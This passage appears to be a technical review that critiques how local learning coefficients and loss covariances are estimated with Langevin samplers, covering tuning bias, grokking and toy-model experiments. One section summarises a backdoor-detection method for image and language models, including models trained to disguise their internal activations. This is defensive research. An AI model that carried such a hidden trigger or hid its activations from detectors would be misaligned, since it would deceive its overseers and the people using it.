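| Shirodkar and Narayanan | one-block transformer | $10^{-3}$ | 82 (for batches of 512) | 300 | 1,100 | 3.7 |

The last column gives the curvature at which a direction in a quadratic bowl gets half its full weight under perfect sampling. This curvature varies by a factor of more than 200,000 across the table. A direction of curvature 0.1 gets almost its full weight at the settings in the first two rows, but less than 3% of it at those in the last row. The number of chains also varies, from one per network for Hitchcock and Hoogland to 12 in the lattice study.

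Shirodkar and Narayanan set $n\beta$ to a default from Timaeus' library, $B/\log B$, where $B$ is the batch size instead of the number of training examples. A user might double the batch from 512 to 1,024 only to reduce noise, but with this default, doing so also raises $n\beta$ from 82 to 148 and changes the sampled region.

### A curve that depends on the sampler

Hitchcock and Hoogland compared samplers on attention heads from a four-layer, attention-only language model. Preconditioned SGLD gave consistent LLC curves over training for these heads, but plain SGLD did not.

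A quadratic example shows how plain SGLD can distort the shape of such a curve. Suppose 1,000 directions matter, and the curvature of each rises from 0.01 to 0.1 during training. The LLC stays at 500. At the settings of Carroll and colleagues, a perfect sampler would give an estimate of 484 at first and 498 later, but plain SGLD would give about 24 and then about 190. The SGLD estimate rises about eightfold, even though the LLC is constant, because the chain approaches its final spread sooner where the loss is steeper.

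Preconditioning reduces this effect because it shortens the steps as the gradients grow. If typical gradients are proportional to the square root of the curvature, a preconditioned chain's estimate that also started at 24 would rise only to about 73, which is still a threefold increase even though the LLC itself has not changed.

Consistent curves are therefore a good sign but can still be wrong. The preconditioned sampler also has its own bias when gradient noise is weak compared with curvature. If that balance shifts as the network learns, the curve can show a false trend even when it is smooth and repeatable.

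### Order and size can come apart

Errors in the size of LLC estimates might not matter as long as the estimates are in the right order. Shirodkar and Narayanan ran two tests relevant to this argument on linear networks with known LLCs.

The first test used two-layer networks with 10 inputs, 5 outputs and a narrow middle layer. The 14 combinations of middle width and target rank have LLCs from 9 to 25. With $\gamma = 300$, the estimates were in nearly the right order, and their rank correlation with the true LLCs was 0.98 (identical orders give 1, unrelated ones about 0). With $\gamma = 5$, chosen to make the estimates match the known LLCs, they averaged 99% of the true value, but the rank correlation fell to 0.72.

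Larger errors in the estimates must have caused most of this fall. Shirodkar and Narayanan attribute it to nearly tied LLCs, which errors below 1% could reorder, but any two different LLCs in this set are more than 2% apart, and individual estimates ranged from 61% to 103% of the true value. The high correlation at $\gamma = 300$ is not strong evidence, because multiplying the middle width by the target's rank gives a correlation of 0.99 without any sampling.

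In the second test, three-layer linear networks had 20 inputs, 20 outputs and hidden widths from 16 to 128. Shirodkar and Narayanan tuned the sampler in three ways and applied each to the same trained networks:

| Tuning | $\epsilon$ | $\gamma$ | Estimates, from narrowest to widest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, on a single network | $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-3}$ | 100 or 300 | 3.7 to 6.7 |
| $\epsilon$ retuned for each network | $10^{-3}$ | 100 | 0.16 to 0.50 |
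| Both retuned for each network | varied | mostly 300 to 1,000 | 0.014 to 0.081 |

The first row has two pairs of settings because the paper gives different values in different places. The absolute estimates differ by a factor of about 100 between the first and last rows, but the order of the networks was the same under all three tunings. In each case, the estimate rose with the hidden width and fell as the target lost rank.

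The true LLC stays at 200 at every exact solution for all hidden widths above 20. Aoyagi's formula gives 200 as the smallest possible value. The largest possible value is also 200, because the LLC is at most half the codimension of the set of solutions, and that codimension is at most 400 because a solution has to match only the $20 \times 20 = 400$ entries of the target matrix.

Shirodkar and Narayanan attribute the trend with width to the difference between the LLC at the trained weights and the smallest LLC among all solutions, but in these networks the two are equal. An estimate of 5 is 2.5% of the correct value, and although all three tunings give the same order, that order is an artefact.

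The pull towards the trained weights is a likely cause. When it is much stronger than the loss in every direction, the estimate reduces to $n\beta/2\gamma$ times the total curvature, which can change with width and rank while the LLC stays the same. The pull can't be the only cause, though. From the first row to the second, $\gamma$ stays the same or falls, and $\epsilon$ stays the same or rises. In a quadratic bowl, neither change could lower the estimate, yet it fell more than tenfold. Either the trained weights were not quite at a minimum or the runs differed in some other way.

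The tuning rule made the problem worse because it tends to select a strong pull. Among settings that passed tests of agreement between chains and of effective sample size, it chose the one whose estimates varied least relative to their average. Chains under a strong pull settle quickly and give similar estimates. Shirodkar and Narayanan recognise this and describe the resulting neighbourhoods as too small.

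### Cheaper measures in networks that grok

Shirodkar and Narayanan mainly aim to detect degeneracy without running a chain. They look for "dead directions", along which the Fisher information (the average squared slope of the log-probability) vanishes as the weights approach the minimum. They use two matrices for each layer. One holds the layer's outputs on a sample of inputs, and its smallest singular value is near zero when some combination of units is almost always inactive. The other averages the products of single-example gradients at that layer, and from it they take the smallest positive eigenvalue and the sum of the logarithms of all positive eigenvalues.

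An LLC estimate for one checkpoint of a small network took 4,890 milliseconds on a single graphics card. Computing the singular value was about 130 times faster, at 38 milliseconds, and computing the eigenvalues was about 300 times faster, at 16 milliseconds. The eigenvalue calculation loses some of this advantage in large models, because its running time grows with the cube of the layer's width.

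They tracked both kinds of measure during grokking, a network's delayed improvement on new examples, in two tasks with 30 training seeds each. The first task was modular addition with a one-block transformer. The second was sparse parity, in which a network has to find the three bits out of 30 that determine the answer.

| Factor by which the LLC estimate changed | Modular addition | Sparse parity |
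|---|---|---|
| Before grokking | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| During grokking | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Afterwards | 1.05 | 1.10 |

The LLC estimate changed mostly before the networks began to generalise. This could reflect a real change in geometry, but it could also arise because early checkpoints are further from a minimum and the estimate depends on how far the loss can still fall.

The spectral measures clearly separated the periods before and after grokking on both tasks ($p < 0.001$). For the LLC, the difference was marginal on modular addition ($p \approx 0.05$) and clear on sparse parity ($p < 0.001$). But the sparse-parity runs used $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$ and $\gamma = 100$, settings that failed the paper's own tests of sampling quality. Retuning led to $\epsilon = 10^{-3}$ and $\gamma = 1{,}000$, but the published 30-seed results still come from the original settings.

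A separate comparison covered modular-addition transformers of four widths, and 101 of the 120 runs grokked. The average LLC estimates were 821, 517, 666 and 627 from narrowest to widest, and the estimates had almost no rank correlation with width. Shirodkar and Narayanan describe the LLC as flat, while the spectral measures changed by many orders of magnitude.

But the two narrower widths used $\gamma = 1{,}000$ and the two wider used 300. If the pull dominated, re-estimating the narrower networks at $\gamma = 300$ would multiply their estimates by about 3.3, to roughly 2,700 and 1,700. The LLC estimate would then fall steeply with width. We can't tell from these runs whether the LLC depends on width, and the true trend is unknown.

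The spectral comparison has a similar problem. The sum of logarithms has one term for each positive eigenvalue, and wider layers have more positive eigenvalues. Part of the sum's almost perfect correlation with width therefore comes from the number of terms.

### Different training seeds

At one width, Shirodkar and Narayanan repeated the LLC estimates for five training seeds with about nine times as many sampling steps. The spread attributed to the sampler fell from 15.9 to 10.6, while the spread between training seeds hardly changed, from 80.1 to 75.9. More sampling would therefore not make the five networks' estimates agree. Their disagreement could come from real differences between the networks or from a sampling bias that differs between them.

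Variation between seeds matters most when a study links a change in the LLC to a particular event in training. An informal experiment tested such a link in the toy model of superposition, the small network that compresses several features into two dimensions. The event was a jump from about 1.81 to 2 in effective rank, a soft count of the independent directions that the weights use. Of 20 training runs that were identical except for their seeds, only about a quarter showed the expected plateau followed by a jump.

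When a clean jump did occur, the LLC estimate at that point was higher than at randomly chosen points in the same run. The features had emerged much earlier, around step 700, so the higher estimate accompanied a later reorganisation rather than their first appearance.

The experimenter then varied the sparsity, the fraction of inputs that are zero. At a sparsity of 0.3, the network keeps two features and no jump occurs, yet the LLC estimate drifted about three times as much over training as it did at a sparsity of 0.7, where jumps can occur. The experimenter concluded that drift in the LLC mostly reflects general changes during training and cannot be used alone to tell when a network forms a new circuit (a group of weights that carries out a particular computation).

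Differences in input scale complicate the comparison between sparsities. With 70% of inputs active instead of 30%, the average squared input is about 2.3 times as large, and the curvature of the loss should rise by a similar factor. If the pull dominated the estimates, they would rise by that factor too, so a threefold drift need not mean a threefold change in geometry. The control run is still a good reason not to interpret every rise or fall as an event.

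Shirodkar and Narayanan's result in the same toy model lacks such a control. In a single run, the LLC estimate fell from 0.243 at random initialisation to 0.075 at step 250, which they identify as the main transition. Random initial weights are not at a minimum, so almost any early training could change the estimate.

### When relative changes are enough

The case for LLC curves is that they agree with events researchers can observe without a sampler. In Elliott and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiments, for example, the LLC estimate, averaged over 25 networks, rose each time the agents changed strategy. Hitchcock and Hoogland argue that relative changes often matter more than absolute values for this use.

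The argument works if the sampler multiplies every LLC by about the same factor, as it seems to with small steps in deep linear networks. But if the curvatures change during training, the factor changes too, as in the eightfold rise above.

Agreement between two settings is weak evidence if both have the same error, as the three tunings of the linear networks show. A better test would change the settings enough to move the curvature cutoff substantially, and would also plot the training loss and total curvature over the same checkpoints. If the LLC curve has the same shape as either of those curves, that simpler quantity may explain it. Repeating the analysis over many training seeds, including runs in which the event never happens, would show whether the LLC carries information about that event.

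### Which errors cancel in a covariance?

Susceptibilities, Bayesian influence functions and loss kernels depend on how losses vary together along the chain. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use an approximation that helps to show which sampler errors affect them. Suppose the losses on two examples have slopes $g_i$ and $g_i'$ along direction $i$ of a quadratic bowl. To leading order, their covariance is

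$$\operatorname{Cov}[\ell, \ell'] \approx \sum_i \frac{g_i\,g_i'}{n\beta h_i + \gamma}.$$

Each denominator is the total curvature along one direction, so its inverse is the variance of the weights along that direction. Unlike the LLC estimate, the formula does not contain the loss at $w^*$.

Starting on a slope also distorts a covariance less than an LLC estimate. If the average loss is exactly linear, the slope shifts the sampled region without changing its width, so the slope of 0.1 that gave an LLC estimate of −1,000 would leave the covariance between two linear losses unchanged. In a curved landscape, the chain would move towards a lower loss, and the covariance would then describe the weights it reached instead of the checkpoint.

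Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of the two losses gives a correlation, which removes any error that widens the samples' spread by the same factor in every direction. Keenan and colleagues use correlations for a different reason. Losses on anomalous inputs tend to vary more when the weights move, and this variation could dominate the raw covariance.

Errors in the sampler's variances are also tolerable when two examples' losses depend on entirely different directions, because every term in the sum is then zero whatever the variances are. Even a poor sampler can therefore be used to detect that the examples have nothing in common, as long as it does not make movements along different directions correlated.

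### Where covariances fail too

Short chains also affect covariances. If gradient noise has its usual strength, the average of $g_i^2$ over examples is $h_i$, so direction $i$ adds $h_i/(n\beta h_i+\gamma)$ on average to the variance of a single example's loss. This is $2/n\beta$ times its contribution to the LLC estimate. A chain that misses shallow directions therefore loses the same share of the average variance as of the LLC estimate, and converting covariances to correlations does not restore the missing directions.

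The loss can even reverse a ranking. Consider a query example that shares a slope of 1 with example A along a direction of curvature 10, and a slope of 0.02 with example B along a direction of curvature 0.0001. At $n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma = 0.01$:

| | Covariance with A | Covariance with B |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect sampler | 0.0033 | 0.031 |
| Chains as short as those of Carroll and colleagues | 0.0033 | 0.00007 |

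B should be about nine times as influential as A, but in the estimates from the chains, A is about 50 times as influential as B. Such reversals are most likely for examples that depend on shallow directions, which may include rare patterns in the data.

The result also depends on how the user combines chains. The table measures variation across all the chains together. If the user instead computes the covariance within each chain and averages the results, only movement during the 1,500 retained steps counts. The variance along an almost flat direction then falls from 0.16 to about 0.013, which makes B's apparent influence another 13 times smaller. The variance along steep directions, where the chain has mixed, would hardly change.

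Gradient noise can create covariances that the target distribution does not have, which may explain why groups by label appeared in the untrained image classifier. Repeating the run with larger batches, or with a smaller $\epsilon$ and a proportionally longer chain, would test whether such groups are present in the target distribution.

Random error also makes small correlations hard to measure. With only 45 effectively independent draws from a chain, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.15. Averaging over many examples does not remove all of this error, because all the correlations are computed from the same sampled weights.

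A correlation can be stable only because the settings are extreme. If the pull dominates in every direction, all the denominators are close to $\gamma$, and the correlation becomes the cosine similarity between the two gradients at $w^*$ (the cosine of the angle between them). A chain that is too short for either the loss or the pull to affect it much gives the same correlation, because it spreads equally in all directions. Results that stay the same across such settings might be computable from the gradients without sampling. Comparing them with the cosine similarity would show how much the chain adds.

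The leading-order formula also omits the curvature of each example's own loss. The effect of this omission becomes negligible as the posterior narrows, but with $n\beta$ fixed at a small value, the posterior does not necessarily narrow as the dataset grows. When the network fits an example almost perfectly, the slope of that example's loss is close to zero, so the omitted terms may dominate.

### Tests that do not depend on the sampler

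Experimenters can sometimes directly check predictions based on these covariances. Keenan and colleagues look for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model behave as an attacker wants. They sample weights around the trained network and measure how strongly the loss on the model's own answer to a new input correlates with the losses on a small set of trusted examples. A weak correlation suggests that the model reached its answer by an unusual mechanism. Since the experimenters know which inputs contain the trigger, they can measure how accurately the method detects them.

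The method averaged 0.93 on a standard measure of backdoor defence across seven attacks and four image datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, it scored a triggered input as more suspicious than a clean one at least 98% of the time for each type of backdoor, including in models trained to disguise their internal activations.

Their explanation is that a backdoor has to operate along directions that are flat for normal inputs, or it would damage normal performance and someone would notice. Clean and triggered inputs would then depend largely on different directions, and a covariance tolerates wrong variances best in that case. The detection results are strong evidence that the correlations are useful, but weak evidence about whether the chain reached its target distribution, because a detector only has to separate two groups.

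*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* describes an experiment that retrains a transformer. The original model learned to generate $16 \times 16$ lattices in which a connected cluster of occupied sites spans from bottom to top. The researchers measured a susceptibility using only the losses at critical sites, which must be occupied for a spanning cluster to exist given the sites already generated. This susceptibility was largest when the lattices were sparsely occupied, and the researchers predicted that sparse lattices would make spanning clusters easier to learn.

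They then trained new models on data weighted towards sparse or dense lattices. The models given a higher share of sparse lattices learned to generate spanning clusters faster, and those given a higher share of dense ones learned more slowly. This confirms the direction of the prediction without relying on a sampler, but with only two possible directions, the prediction had a fair chance of being right by luck. The experiment does not test the size of the susceptibility.

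The result depended heavily on which losses were included. With every site included, the susceptibility was negative for sparse lattices and positive for dense ones, changing sign near the average density of the training data. The paper attributes this pattern to how well the model fits different parts of its training data, not to how hard spanning clusters are to learn. Averaging over all sites would have hidden the useful signal, even if the chain sampled accurately.

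### Larger language models

Pythia-6.9B, the model used in the Langevin experiments, is about 70 times larger than the 100-million-weight language models for which researchers have estimated LLCs. The experiments set $n\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 300$, which puts the curvature cutoff at 30. Directions of curvature 0 and 3 would then have variances of 1/300 and 1/330, which differ by only 10%. Correlations should therefore be close to the cosine similarity of gradients, unless much steeper directions or the curvature of individual losses matter.

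A cutoff that high does not guarantee that the samples stay close to the trained weights. With this pull, each weight in a flat direction can still vary with a standard deviation of about 0.06, while a common initialisation for a layer with 4,096 inputs gives the weights a standard deviation of about 0.016. If many directions are flat, a chain that runs long enough would move most weights by several times their initial scale. A shorter chain would stay closer, but its length would then determine the region sampled as much as $\gamma$ does. A study at this scale should therefore report how far the weights moved and how much the loss rose.
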